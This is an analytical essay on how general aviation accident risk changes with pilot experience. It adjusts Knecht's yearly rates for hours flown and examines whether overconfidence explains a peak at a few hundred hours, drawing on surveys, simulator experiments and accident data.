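If experienced pilots fly more than new ones, they will have a higher yearly accident rate even if each hour is just as safe. Suppose every pilot has 8 accidents per 100,000 hours. Pilots who fly 40 hours a year then have a 0.32 percent chance of an accident each year, and pilots who fly 120 hours have a 0.96 percent chance. If the first group had about 80 total hours and the second about 500, the yearly rate would triple between 80 and 500 total hours. Knecht's curve for pilots without an instrument rating rises by somewhat more than that over the same range, so extra flying alone could explain most of the rise.

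### Instrument-rated pilots by the year and by the hour

Knecht estimated the annual flight hours of the pilots in his sample by doubling the hours they had reported, usually at a medical examination, for the previous six months. The two kinds of rate can be compared using his table of these estimates. The accidents counted are those over 4.65 years that were serious or fatal.

| | Instrument rating | No instrument rating |
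|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 28,360 | 39,327 |
| Accidents | 832 | 1,036 |
| Accidents per year | 179 | 223 |
| Hours flown per year, all pilots | 7,805,950 | 2,630,452 |
| Hours per pilot per year | 275 | 67 |
| Accidents per pilot per year | 0.63% | 0.57% |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 2.29 | 8.47 |

Pilots with the rating had about 11 percent more accidents per pilot than those without it, but about 3.7 times fewer per hour, because they flew about 4.1 times as many hours. Someone choosing which group to insure for a year would want the per-pilot figure, and a passenger choosing whom to fly with for an hour would want the per-hour figure.

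The hourly advantage is probably overstated, however, because Knecht counted general aviation accidents, while the hours that pilots report to the FAA include airline work. Hunter's *Airman Research Questionnaire* (1995) was an FAA survey of nearly 7,000 pilots. According to the FAA's medical records, the airline transport pilots who answered it had flown an average of 178 hours in the previous six months, far more than they flew privately.

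Rated pilots would have about the same hourly accident rate as unrated pilots if only about 75 of their 275 yearly hours were in general aviation, since 0.63 percent divided by 75 hours is about 8.4 accidents per 100,000 hours. This is plausible. Airline transport pilots told Hunter they had flown an average of 340 hours in the past year, 271 of them for hire. Commercial pilots had flown 108 hours, 27 for hire. Subtracting the paid hours leaves 69 and 81. Some paid flying, such as crop-dusting, is general aviation, so their general aviation hours are somewhat higher. The hourly rate for rated pilots could therefore be anything from a quarter of the rate for unrated pilots to nearly the same.

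Doubling six-month hours to estimate annual hours is a smaller problem. Hunter asked for both six-month and twelve-month totals, and doubling the six-month total would have underestimated the twelve-month total by 5 to 15 percent, depending on the certificate.

### Equal bins and exposure

Knecht divided the accidents in each 100-hour bin of total flight time by the number of pilots who were in that bin when the FAA drew the sample. That number depends on how long pilots take to cross the bin, so his curves don't fully account for exposure. Knecht maintains that they do, because every pilot who crosses a bin flies the same 100 hours in it.

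Suppose 100 pilots a year enter the bin from 200 to 300 hours, and the accident rate there is 10 per 100,000 hours. Pilots in the bin then fly a total of 10,000 hours a year and have one accident a year. If each pilot flies 50 hours a year, they spend two years in the bin, so it holds 200 pilots at any time and the yearly accident rate per pilot is 0.5 percent. If each flies 200 hours a year, they spend six months there, so the bin holds 50 pilots and the yearly rate is 2 percent. The yearly rate is four times as high in the second case even though the risk per hour is the same.

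Equal bins would have controlled for exposure if Knecht had divided by the number of pilots who crossed each bin. His data did not include that number because they covered accident-free pilots at only a single moment.

He acknowledges part of the problem later in the report, saying that his estimate assumes all pilots fly the same number of hours a year. He accepts that this is false for any one pilot but says it can be ignored in large samples. A large sample averages out chance differences between pilots, but it does not remove a general tendency for pilots with more total hours to fly more each year, which could produce his curve.

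Knecht divides his yearly rates by 100 to get an hourly risk. The table above also shows the average error this causes. For rated pilots, who reported 275 hours a year, he overstates the risk per hour by a factor of 2.75. For unrated pilots, who flew 67 hours a year, he understates it by about a third.

### Why no one publishes hours by experience

Calculating accidents per hour at each level of experience requires an estimate of how many hours pilots at that level fly. The FAA's annual activity survey can't supply one because it covers aircraft rather than pilots. The survey is the only source of information on the hours that general aviation aircraft fly, according to *FAA Survey Measures Safety, Determines Funding, and Informs the Impact of Aviation* (2026), from the National Air Transportation Association, a trade body. The FAA's *Methodology for the 2021 General Aviation and Part 135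 Activity Survey* (2023) reports that the agency drew 85,128 aircraft from the 270,599 eligible aircraft on its register, sorted by type, region, age and whether they flew charters.

A flying club's aircraft may have thirty regular pilots, some with 60 hours of experience and some with 6,000, and the survey is not designed to divide the aircraft's flight hours among them.

The other main source, which Knecht used, is the hours that pilots report at medical examinations. These reports are becoming less complete because many private pilots now fly under BasicMed, which does not require a current FAA medical certificate.

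The FAA has compared BasicMed pilots with those who hold ordinary medical certificates. A passage apparently from that study, quoted in the forum thread *FAA reports that BasicMed as safe as Third Class medical*, warns that a yearly accident rate per pilot depends on the "unwarranted assumption" that everyone flies the same amount. BasicMed pilots reported flying 20 percent more a year, so with equal risk per hour they would have had 20 percent more accidents per pilot. The passage adds that the hourly rate also depends on pilots reporting their six-month hours accurately and on those hours being typical of the whole study period.

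Kay, Hillman and colleagues (1994), in *Age 60 Study. Part III*, linked the FAA's certificate and medical files to the NTSB's accident file and used recent and total flight time to measure exposure. They charted accident rates by age because they wanted to know whether the rule requiring airline pilots to retire at 60 was justified. One of their main comparisons for holders of the third-class medical certificate, the usual one for private pilots, left out anyone with 500 total hours or fewer, which excluded everyone in Craig's band. The same kind of file could have produced accident rates per flight hour by experience.

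Hunter's survey could fill some of the gap. He did it because the FAA knew a lot about pilots who had accidents but little about the rest. He mailed questionnaires to 19,657 pilots and got usable answers from 6,735, about a third. Respondents reported their flight hours for the past six months, the past year and their whole career, and some spent up to four hours going through their logbooks.

Private pilots averaged 50 hours in the past year, but half of them flew 30 or fewer. The average matches the 50 hours assumed for Craig's private pilots in the earlier comparison with his students, but the 10 solo hours assumed for the students are still a guess.

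Hunter's report gives these totals by certificate but doesn't break down yearly hours by career hours. The original answers to his survey, if they survive, would allow that breakdown. Half of the 2,548 private pilots had fewer than about 445 career hours, so dividing that half into five equal groups would put roughly 250 pilots in each. Given the spread he found in yearly hours, each group's average would have a standard error of about 4 hours. That would be precise enough to detect a difference between, for example, 40 hours a year among pilots with 80 career hours and 60 among those with 400.

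The answers would now be three decades old, and two-thirds of the sample didn't reply. Hunter checked for bias by using FAA and NTSB records to compare the pilots who replied with those who didn't. The two groups had similar total hours and similar accident involvement, at 3.0 percent for those who replied and 3.3 percent for those who didn't. Private pilots who replied had flown slightly more in the previous six months, 25 hours compared with 23.

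### What Knecht's curve might look like per hour

Until someone makes such a breakdown, the effect of exposure on Knecht's curve depends on how we assume yearly flying changes with total hours. The table below uses his curve for unrated pilots, few of whom would have been flying for an airline. It assumes that a pilot with 250 total hours flies 67 hours a year, the average for unrated pilots, and compares three cases: yearly flying stays the same at every level of experience, rises with the square root of total hours, or rises in proportion to total hours.

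| Total flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours if yearly flying is constant | If it rises with the square root | If it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 250 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 350 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

If pilots fly the same number of hours each year regardless of experience, the hourly accident rate has the same shape as Knecht's yearly rate and peaks near 500 total hours. If yearly flying increases with the square root of total hours, the peak moves down to about 350 hours, the top of Craig's range, and the rate is almost level between 250 and 500. If yearly flying increases in proportion to total hours, the peak disappears and the newest pilots have the highest risk per hour.

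Hunter's survey gives some support to the idea that yearly flying hours rise with the square root of career hours. The median commercial pilot in his survey had about 3.5 times the career hours of the median private pilot and flew about 1.8 times as many hours a year, close to the square root of 3.5, which is about 1.9. But this compares pilots with different certificates, some of whom fly for a living, and yearly hours may rise differently among private pilots.

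The proportional case would hold exactly if all pilots had been flying for the same number of years, because a pilot with twice the total hours would then have averaged twice as many hours a year. Knecht's sample comes closer to this than the whole pilot population does, since it includes only people licensed after 1995.

Accident counts provide a partial check. As with Craig's counts, if the pilot population is steady, no more pilots can pass through a later block of hours than an earlier one. *Risk by experience* lists 77 fatal accidents since 2008 in the block from 50 to 100 hours, and an average of 98 per 50-hour block between 100 and 350 hours. The fatal accident rate per hour should therefore be at least a quarter higher on average in the later blocks, and higher still if many pilots give up along the way.

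That counts against the proportional case, in which the hourly rate falls from the start. The evidence is modest, because a count of 77 could vary by about 9 in either direction by chance. The lower block also includes students still under supervision, whom Knecht left out. The rise in hourly risk after the first 100 hours may be partly or wholly due to the difference between supervised and unsupervised flying.

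The decline at higher hours depends less on the assumption. In all three cases, the accident rate per hour at 2,000 hours is less than half its highest value. If experienced pilots fly more each year, adjusting for hours flown makes their flying look safer than Knecht's yearly rates suggest. His curve is unreliable at that end, but studies of more experienced pilots also provide evidence about this range.

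### Studies that measure flying time

Li, Baker and colleagues (2003), in *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement*, followed 3,306 commuter airline and air taxi pilots, aged 45 to 54 at the start, from 1987 to 1997. The pilots flew 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes, or 5.1 per million hours. Adjusted for age, the risk of a crash was 57 percent lower for pilots who began with 5,000 to 9,999 total hours than for those who began with fewer. The benefit levelled off at 10,000 hours.

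Li and colleagues recorded the hours flown during the study, so greater flying time among the experienced pilots is unlikely to explain the result. With only 66 crashes, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 13 percent reduction to a 79 percent one. The groups also became less distinct over time. The average pilot flew about 3,900 hours during the study, so someone who started with 4,000 hours could have finished with nearly 8,000 and still counted as less experienced.

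The study suggests that hourly accident risk falls with experience far beyond Craig's band, at least among professionals. It can't show at what point the risk starts to fall, because even a middle-aged commuter pilot with under 5,000 hours is very experienced compared with most private pilots. The pilots in the study also flew for employers and had to meet stricter medical standards than private pilots do.

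A 1982 analysis by the FAA's Safety Analysis Division found that among private pilots aged 20 to 25, the accident rate was over 20 percent higher for those with roughly 100 to 400 hours than for those with 51 to 100. Salvatore, Stearns and colleagues (1986) report the result in *Air transport pilot involvement in general aviation accidents*. The analysis predates Craig's book by almost two decades and uses nearly the same range of hours. Comparing pilots of the same age also rules out youth as the explanation for the difference.

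Salvatore and colleagues don't say whether the rate is per pilot or per hour. If it is per hour, it is direct evidence that risk rises after the first 100 hours. If it is per pilot, it shows very little, because the more experienced group could produce the same result just by flying 20 percent more each year. They probably did fly more, since a 22-year-old with 300 hours has had only a few years to log them. Either way, a difference of about 20 percent is much smaller than the increase in Knecht's yearly rate, by a factor of 2.6 between 78 and 250 hours.

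Salvatore and colleagues compared airline transport pilots with private pilots on personal flights, using accidents from 1973 to 1983 that involved a single powered airplane with no more than two pilots aboard. Airline transport pilots made up 7.5 percent of the pilot population and had 613 of these accidents. Private pilots made up 42.5 percent and had 13,219, or about 3.8 times as many per pilot.

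This comparison also depends on how much each group flew. Airline transport pilots who had accidents had flown more than four times as many hours in the previous 90 days as private pilots who had accidents, but mostly in other kinds of aircraft. In the make and model that crashed, the airline transport pilots had flown 25 hours and the private pilots 21. Salvatore and colleagues concluded that the airline transport pilots had at least equal exposure and were also safer per hour. But these hours come only from pilots who had accidents, and pilots who fly often are overrepresented in that group, so they don't show how much the average airline transport pilot flies small aircraft on days off.

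In Hunter's survey, which covers a later period, airline transport pilots flew about 26 hours a year for pleasure and personal business, and private pilots flew about 49. Applying those hours to the earlier accidents gives private pilots about twice the accident rate of airline transport pilots per hour, compared with 3.8 times per pilot. This estimate is rough because flying habits may have changed between the two periods, but it suggests that highly trained and experienced pilots are safer in each hour of personal flying.

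### Results that seem to conflict

Researchers working from accident records have variously found that more experienced pilots are more likely to be in fatal accidents, that their accidents are less likely to involve pilot error, and that experience makes no difference to whether an accident is fatal. These results contradict each other if they are taken as answers to one question. But a study that includes only accidents can't estimate the chance of having one. It can only compare accidents by whether someone died or whether the pilot was to blame.

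The share of accidents that are fatal can rise with experience even as flying becomes safer. In the 2024 figures, 1.5 percent of landing accidents and 61 percent of weather accidents were fatal. If new pilots had 100 landing accidents and 5 weather accidents in a given number of hours, and experienced pilots had 50 and 5, then at those rates the experienced pilots would have fewer fatal accidents, but about 7 percent of their accidents would be fatal, compared with 4 percent for new pilots.

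| | New pilots | Experienced pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Landing accidents | 100 | 50 |
| Weather accidents | 5 | 5 |
| Expected fatal accidents | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Share of accidents that are fatal | 4.3% | 6.9% |

The experienced pilots have about half as many accidents and fewer fatal ones. But a larger share of their accidents are fatal, so a study limited to accident records would associate experience with a higher risk of death.

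Findings about pilot error have a similar limitation. Salvatore and colleagues found that pilot mistakes caused a smaller share of airline transport pilots' accidents, and maintenance problems a larger one. The shares alone don't show whether these pilots made fewer mistakes, which would leave mechanical failures as a larger part of the total, or flew aircraft that broke down more often.

Knecht cites a 2007 regression by Bazargan and Guzhva in which the logarithm of total flight hours predicted deaths in general aviation. He took this as a sign that the relation between experience and risk is not a straight line. But the regression modeled deaths among pilots who had accidents, which doesn't have the same curve as accidents among all pilots, so the result has little bearing on where the accident rate peaks.

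Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies address different questions. The finding about pilot error is compatible with either finding about deaths. The studies disagree directly only on whether experience makes an accident more likely to be fatal. One found that it does, and another found no link. This may be because they included different kinds of accident or adjusted differently for weather, darkness and fire.

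## Confidence that grows faster than skill

Craig blames the peak on pilots who think they have mastered the aircraft before they have met its rarer dangers. His explanation rests on four premises:

1. A pilot's skill grows slowly after she earns her certificate.
2. Her confidence grows faster.
3. Her confidence decides which flights she attempts.
4. Those flights cause the extra accidents at a few hundred hours.

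Overconfidence is the gap between the chance of success a pilot gives herself and her actual success rate. If *c*(*x*) is her own estimate for a demanding flight when she has *x* total hours, and *s*(*x*) is her actual success rate, then

overconfidence(*x*) = *c*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)

The gap between confidence and skill widens while confidence grows faster and narrows once skill grows faster. The four premises therefore explain why accidents would rise, but not why they would fall again. For accidents to fall, skill must later grow faster than confidence, and the premises don't imply that this turning point comes at 350 hours rather than 35 or 3,500.

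### Why a pilot flies on into bad weather

Researchers have tested the argument mainly by studying whether pilots flying under visual rules turn back when the weather ahead gets worse. Crashes in such weather are usually fatal. Overconfidence is only one reason pilots fly on into it.

Suppose visibility has dropped to two miles, and a pilot without an instrument rating has a 95 percent chance of getting through safely. Most pilots would want much better odds than that. She might fly on for any of these reasons:

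| Reason | What she believes | What would change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in her ability | Most pilots would have a 95 percent chance in two miles, but hers is 99.5 percent | A true picture of her own skill |
| Ignorance of the hazard | Anyone has a 99.5 percent chance in two miles | The accident record |
| Misreading the weather | Visibility is four miles, which is safe enough | The true visibility |
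| Tolerance of a known risk | Her chance is 95 percent, and she will accept that | A stronger reason to avoid the risk |

Craig's argument depends on pilots misjudging their own ability. Pilots who misread the weather or don't know the hazard also overrate their chances, so they are overconfident in a broad sense, but their error is a different one. A pilot has misjudged her ability if she would still overrate her chances after learning the true visibility and the accident record.

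AOPA suggests that pilots may not understand how dangerous instrument conditions are, partly because many never enter real cloud during training. They practise with a device that blocks their view all at once, whereas real weather often closes in gradually. *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000) reports that 13 of 32 pilots tested at the University of Illinois did not know that a general aviation flight is riskier than an airline flight.

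The FAA's 1991 advisory circular *Aeronautical Decision Making* names five "hazardous attitudes" among pilots: anti-authority, impulsivity, invulnerability, macho and resignation. Craig focuses on invulnerability, the belief that accidents happen only to pilots who are less sharp or less prepared. He counters it with the 8,854 accidents in his latest data that everyone aboard survived with minor injuries or none, and he thinks many of those survivors are reading his book.

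Of the five hazardous attitudes, invulnerability is close to overconfidence, and so is part of the macho attitude, but the other three are different. An impulsive pilot acts before judging the risk or her own skill, an anti-authority pilot resents the rule whatever the danger, and a resigned pilot thinks her own actions make little difference, which is closer to having too little confidence.

A pilot can also have any of these attitudes at any stage. If a sense of invulnerability is as common at 60 hours as at 300, it can't by itself make accidents more frequent at 300, so Craig's argument depends on something that changes with experience.

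### Skill after the checkride

Few studies have directly measured how private pilots' skill changes over their first few hundred hours. Casner, Heraldez and Jones gave ten questions from the FAA's private pilot knowledge test to 60 pilots, who averaged 74.8 percent, not far above the 70 percent needed to pass. The group included flight instructors and people working toward further certificates. They compared the scores with seven characteristics, including total flight time, which together explained only some of the variation. This suggests that book knowledge does not simply accumulate with hours, but exam questions don't test flying skills such as landing in a crosswind.

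Flying skills also fade without practice. Pilots' instrument flying gets worse in the years after they qualify, although a few hours with an instructor can restore it. Half of the private pilots in Hunter's survey had flown 30 hours or fewer in the past year. At 30 hours a year, a pilot takes nine and a half years to get from 65 total hours to 350, and may have been rusty at the start of every spring for six years by the time they reach 250.

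A pilot who makes the same fair-weather trip fifty times will probably land better by the end, but she will have had no practice at noticing falling visibility or getting out of cloud. The premise that skill grows slowly is most plausible for these rarely practised skills, which are the ones Craig has in mind. It is less plausible for landings, which cause most student accidents and which pilots practise on every flight.

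### Confidence after the checkride

The best evidence that confidence can grow faster than skill comes from research outside aviation. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies. In four of them, people learned a task with uncertain clues, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Participants were not overconfident at first, but after a few attempts their confidence far exceeded their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning attributed this to theories that participants had formed from very little evidence. Confidence then levelled off while accuracy kept improving slowly, and later confidence began to rise again. The pattern was similar in the other two studies, which examined financial literacy. Young adults' ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout adulthood.

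Craig's explanation requires this pattern, in which beginners start out humble and become overconfident before their skill catches up. The timing is a problem, though, because the overconfidence appeared after just a few learning experiences. In flying, that could correspond to the days around a first solo, when the instructor still decides whether the student may fly. A second burst of overconfidence might follow the checkride, because new private pilots are beginners at choosing their own flights, but the laboratory tasks can't show whether this happens or how many hours it lasts.

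Pilots also get less feedback on their mistakes than people in the laboratory, which favours Craig's argument. Someone diagnosing zombie diseases can quickly learn that a theory is wrong, but a pilot who takes a bad risk usually lands safely. The founders of the training company King Schools (2015) describe flying on under lowering cloud as beginners, until they were circling low over a town in Tennessee. They got away with it, and they write that pilots who repeatedly get away with a risk stop seeing it as one.

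A pilot can reach that conclusion without being foolish. Suppose she believes, correctly, that flying on in a certain kind of marginal weather ends in an accident 1 time in 20, and she gives this belief as much weight as 20 flights' worth of experience. After *n* safe flights, her updated estimate of the risk is

1 / (20 + *n*)

Suppose a pilot flies in risky weather where the true chance of an accident is 1 in 20 per flight. After ten safe flights, she estimates it at 1 in 30. The chance of ten safe flights in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so about six out of ten pilots who fly in this weather ten times will become more confident although the danger hasn't changed. The other four will have had an accident, and some will have died and can't warn the others.

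Pilots may also learn the wrong lessons from past flights. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes Stephen Walmsley's research on biases in how pilots judge past decisions about flying into poor visibility. If pilots judge a decision by its outcome, they will see a close call that ended well as good judgment.

Surveys of pilots find a lot of optimism. Wilson and Fallshore (2001), in *Optimistic and ability biases in pilots’ decisions and perceptions of risk*, surveyed 57 pilots in a university flight program and 103 general aviation pilots at two FAA safety seminars. The pilots rated their chance of an accident from flying into cloud by mistake, and their ability to avoid cloud or get out of it. Those without instrument training were too optimistic about their chance of an accident and too confident in their ability both to avoid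 cloud and to escape it.

Ratings like these are hard to interpret if pilots are comparing themselves with others, because most pilots can be safer than average. If 90 pilots in 100 have a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident and the other 10 have a 1 in 500 chance, the average chance is about 1 in 3,400, and the 90 are right to say theirs is lower. Confidence about escaping from cloud is better evidence of overoptimism, since few pilots without the training can do it reliably. But overoptimism in the group as a whole doesn't show whether optimism grows between 50 and 350 hours.

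Luciani, Veneziani and colleagues (2022), in *Safety at high altitude*, surveyed 80 licensed pilots in Italy about their self-confidence in flying, using a 14-question scale with a maximum score of 70. The average score was 51. Pilots with more than 20 years' experience scored about 3.5 points higher than the rest, after adjustment for sex and for difficulty in managing emotions. Confidence therefore seems to grow with experience, but comparing pilots above and below 20 years can't show how it changes in the first few. Luciani and colleagues also didn't measure skill, and the more experienced pilots' higher confidence may well be justified.

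### A pattern that guesswork can produce

Only one of the pilot studies described here compared self-ratings with test scores. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect and SIUC University’s Aviation Students*, Pavel, Robertson and Harrison (2012) gave aviation students at Southern Illinois University Carbondale a grammar test and a pilot knowledge test. Students with low scores grossly overestimated their ability, and those with high scores underestimated it. Kruger and Dunning (1999) had first reported this pattern in undergraduates, and argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to see that they lack it.

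The same pattern can appear when nobody has any insight at all. Suppose every student, good or bad, guesses that she is better than 65 percent of her class:

| Group by test score | Average actual percentile | Self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

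Because all the students made the same guess about themselves, the weakest greatly overrated themselves and the best underrated themselves. Luck adds to the effect. Some students scored in the bottom quarter because they had a bad morning, so their self-ratings may be closer to their real knowledge than their scores are.

Self-assessment also depends on the difficulty of the test. According to the Wikipedia article *Dunning–Kruger effect*, *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006) reported three studies that varied how hard a task seemed. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers hardly differed in how well they predicted their standing.

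In the table, the average guess is 65 when the true average must be 50, so the students' overconfidence as a group is real. The artefact affects only the claim that the least skilled are especially bad at judging their own ability. If that claim were true, the newest student pilots would be the most overconfident, and the danger would be greatest at the start. For overconfidence to explain Craig's hump, confidence must be modest at first and excessive later, as Sanchez and Dunning found. *The psychology of being a beginner*, a review of this research, also distinguishes complete beginners from people with a little experience.

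No study appears to have measured confidence and skill in the same pilots across the range from 50 to 500 hours. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) may be the nearest in design. It looked at how well private pilots keep their skills after they qualify. But over two years, a pilot flying 50 hours a year would go only from about 65 hours to 165, a third of Craig's band. The premise that confidence grows faster than skill is therefore an inference from laboratory tasks and from pilots' general optimism.

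Testing it would not be difficult. Researchers could recruit pilots in several bands of total hours, ask each one to estimate her chance of safely completing a set of simulated flights, and then have her fly them. They could then compare the average estimate in each band with the share of flights completed safely. This would avoid the artefact because pilots would be grouped by hours, not by their score on the day. With 100 pilots in a band and one flight each, the success rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large gap between bands but not a small one.

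### Who flew on in the simulator

Wiegmann and Goh's experiment is the most direct test of whether confidence affects which flights pilots attempt. They also published it in a journal as *Visual Flight Rules Flight Into Instrument Meteorological Conditions* (Goh and Wiegmann, 2001). The 32 pilots came from the university's training program and had no instrument rating. Twelve had a pilot certificate and the other 20 were students. They had between 30 and 259 flight hours, with a median of 60 or 78 (the 2000 report gives both), so most were just entering Craig's band.

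Each pilot flew a simulated Cessna 172 on a solo trip of about 85 nautical miles. The weather began just above the legal minimum for visual flight, with five miles of visibility. After about 45 minutes the visibility fell to two miles and the cloud base dropped to 1,500 feet above sea level. The pilots had five minutes to flip a switch if they wanted to divert. Ten diverted, and 22 flew on.

The pilots rated their own skill and judgment against the average pilot on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant average. Those who flew on gave themselves 4.64, and those who diverted gave themselves 4.25. The difference is fairly large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. But with so few pilots it only just reached statistical significance, and Wiegmann and Goh compared the groups on many other measures. The ratings also combine answers from before and after the flight. A pilot who has just turned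 back may rate herself a little lower than one who flew on, in which case the decision would have affected the rating.

Wiegmann and Goh did not test the pilots' skill. They inferred overconfidence because the two groups had similar hours and certificates, so the difference in self-ratings seemed to reflect a difference in self-awareness. But pilots with 80 hours vary in skill, and those who rated themselves higher may have been better pilots.

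Their answers about accidents are closer to the idea of invulnerability. The pilots who flew on thought pilot error caused 39 percent of accidents in general, but gave only a 21 percent chance that it would be the cause if they had an accident themselves. Those who diverted gave 28 and 30 percent. Pilots who diverted also thought weather caused half of all accidents, while those who flew on said about a third. In AOPA's 2024 figures, weather accounted for 23 of 902 accidents to non-commercial airplanes, so both estimates were far too high, though the pilots who flew on were somewhat closer. AOPA's category may be narrower than what the students had in mind.

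The evidence linking confidence to risk-taking is weaker outside this experiment. In Luciani and colleagues' study of 80 pilots, self-confidence had a negative correlation with willingness to take risks (−0.12), but it was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the study's risk scale was not very reliable, and pilots who say they are cautious may still take risks.

In a more recent simulator study, *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024), 36 licensed pilots each made two flights into worsening weather over a coast and a mountain range. They broke the visual flight rules on 42 percent of the flights. The pilots who continued saw the risks differently from the others and were more willing to accept them, so both misjudgment and risk tolerance seem to have contributed. Pilots were also more likely to continue along the coast when they had already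 flown farther, which suggests that reluctance to waste the trip mattered as well as confidence.

Real incidents also show a tendency to press on toward the destination. *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather* (Batt and O’Hare, 2005) analysed 491 Australian accident and incident reports, comparing pilots who had flown into instrument conditions with pilots who had landed early as a precaution or taken other action to avoid the weather. The chance of flying into instrument conditions increased as the trip went on and was highest in the last fifth of the distance.

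How someone describes a choice can change what a pilot decides. Wiegmann and Goh report an experiment that O'Hare and Smitheram published in 1995, in which pilots were less likely to continue a flight if the experimenters led them to see diverting as a gain in safety rather than a loss of time and money. The framing presumably didn't change the pilots' skill or their opinion of it.

### Pilots who misjudge the visibility

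In Wiegmann and Goh's experiment, pilots' estimates of visibility best predicted who would fly on. The true visibility was two miles. On average, pilots who diverted estimated it correctly, while those who flew on overestimated it by 1.4 miles. Their average estimate of about 3.4 miles was just above the three-mile legal minimum for visibility.

Wiegmann and Goh combined visibility estimates, self-rated skill and self-reported frequency of risk-taking in one formula, which predicted 87 percent of the decisions. The visibility estimate had the largest weight, about one and a half times that of self-rated skill. But guessing that everyone would fly on would have been right 69 percent of the time, and a formula fitted to 32 pilots will usually do worse on new ones. Oddly, the pilots who flew on reported less frequent risk-taking than the others did.

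Misreading the weather doesn't explain every case. The overestimates had a standard deviation of about one mile. If they followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the pilots who flew on did so despite putting the visibility below three miles. Overconfidence, tolerance of risk or ignorance could explain those decisions. The pilots also gave their estimates after deciding, so some may have remembered better weather than they saw because they had chosen to fly through it.

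In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) varied when pilots met bad weather. Pilots who met it early flew longer before diverting than those who met it late, and they also thought the weather was better. If pilots pressed on because of the time and effort they had already put into a flight, the late group should have flown longer. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that poor assessment of the weather and lack of experience explained the decisions better than a growing investment in the trip.

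This disagrees with the 2024 result, perhaps because the routes and weather were different. It also has little bearing on overconfidence. Reluctance to waste a trip is one motive for taking a risk, but a pilot can overrate her ability without it.

In Wiegmann and Goh's experiment, 27 of the 32 pilots overestimated the height of the clouds. Those who diverted overestimated it by roughly 2,200 feet, about as much as those who flew on. In an FAA experiment on weather-training videos, researchers told 50 pilots to fly only by visual rules, but nine spent more than ten minutes in simulated instrument conditions. Some may have ignored the instruction, and others may not have noticed that they were breaking it.

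Interviews with pilots who survived real encounters support the same conclusion. Shappell, Hackworth and colleagues (2010), in *Developing Proactive Methods for General Aviation Data Collection*, looked for pilots who had needed help from air traffic controllers or had appeared in the FAA's daily incident bulletins. More than 175 events yielded 25 usable interviews. Shappell and colleagues thought that many of the pilots had not appreciated the hazard, whereas earlier studies of accident reports had often attributed such flights to wilful disregard of the rules.

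The interviews are useful because accident investigators have to guess what a pilot who died was thinking, but they are also open to bias. Even with a promise of anonymity, a pilot talking to government researchers has a reason to say that she misjudged the weather rather than that she knew the rule and broke it. Also, only 25 of the roughly 50 pilots the researchers contacted agreed to talk.

A pilot can misread the weather and also be overconfident. If she estimates 3.4 miles of visibility but knows she might be wrong by a mile or two, she has made an ordinary error and has a reason to turn back. If she is certain of the 3.4 miles, she is overconfident about her ability to judge weather. Wiegmann and Goh asked pilots for an estimate but not how sure they were of it, so their results don't show whether pilots who misread the weather were also overconfident.

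### Whether the bold flights produce the peak

If confidence outran skill as pilots built up hours, pilots with a few hundred hours should press on more readily than those with 60. The studies that compared pilots' decisions with their experience give mixed results:

| Study | Evidence | Link with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and Goh | 32 pilots in a simulator, 30 to 259 hours | No significant difference in hours between those who flew on and those who diverted |
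| Wiegmann and colleagues | Simulated cross-country flight | More experienced pilots turned back sooner |
| *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* | 36 licensed pilots in a simulator | Those who continued tended to be more active and better qualified |
| Batt and O’Hare | 491 Australian reports | Few significant differences in pilots' backgrounds |

Only the 2024 study fits the idea that pilots grow bolder with experience, and its better-qualified pilots may have been bolder because they could handle more. The 2002 result fits the later part of Craig's curve, where pilots become safer with experience, but not the earlier rise. Wiegmann and Goh found no trend in a sample covering most of the hours where the rise should occur, though 32 pilots is too few to rule out a modest one.

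All but the Australian results come from simulators. Udo-Imeh warns in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making* that nearly all the work on this question has the same limitation, and that it remains unclear how experience affects accidents in real bad weather. Wiegmann and Goh's pilots were paid six dollars an hour to sit at a desk, so they had little to lose by flying on. Those who flew on also gave more importance to the chance to use their skill in difficult conditions, which is a reasonable thing to want in a simulator. They rated it 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.8 among those who diverted.

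A simpler version of the argument doesn't require confidence to grow. Twenty of Wiegmann and Goh's 32 pilots were students, and most of the 32 flew on. In real life, a student's instructor would have checked the forecast and might have cancelled the trip. If students are already as bold as new private pilots, accidents will rise when instructors can no longer cancel their flights. Like Craig's point about instructor oversight, this explains a jump at about the time of the checkride but not the later rise in Knecht's yearly rates.

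The size of the peak also helps test whether flights into bad weather could cause it. In *Risk by experience*, 490 fatal accidents fall between 100 and 350 hours. If the rate of the first 100 hours had continued, there would have been 385, so at least 105 of the 490, or 21 percent, are extra.

Wiegmann and Goh report that accidents on flights from visual into instrument conditions made up 2.5 percent of general aviation accidents from 1990 to 1997, and that 75 percent of them were fatal, compared with 18 percent of other accidents. By these figures, such flights caused about one in ten fatal accidents. To account for the whole excess, they would have to cause at least one in five fatal accidents between 100 and 350 hours, twice their overall share, and none in the first 100 hours.

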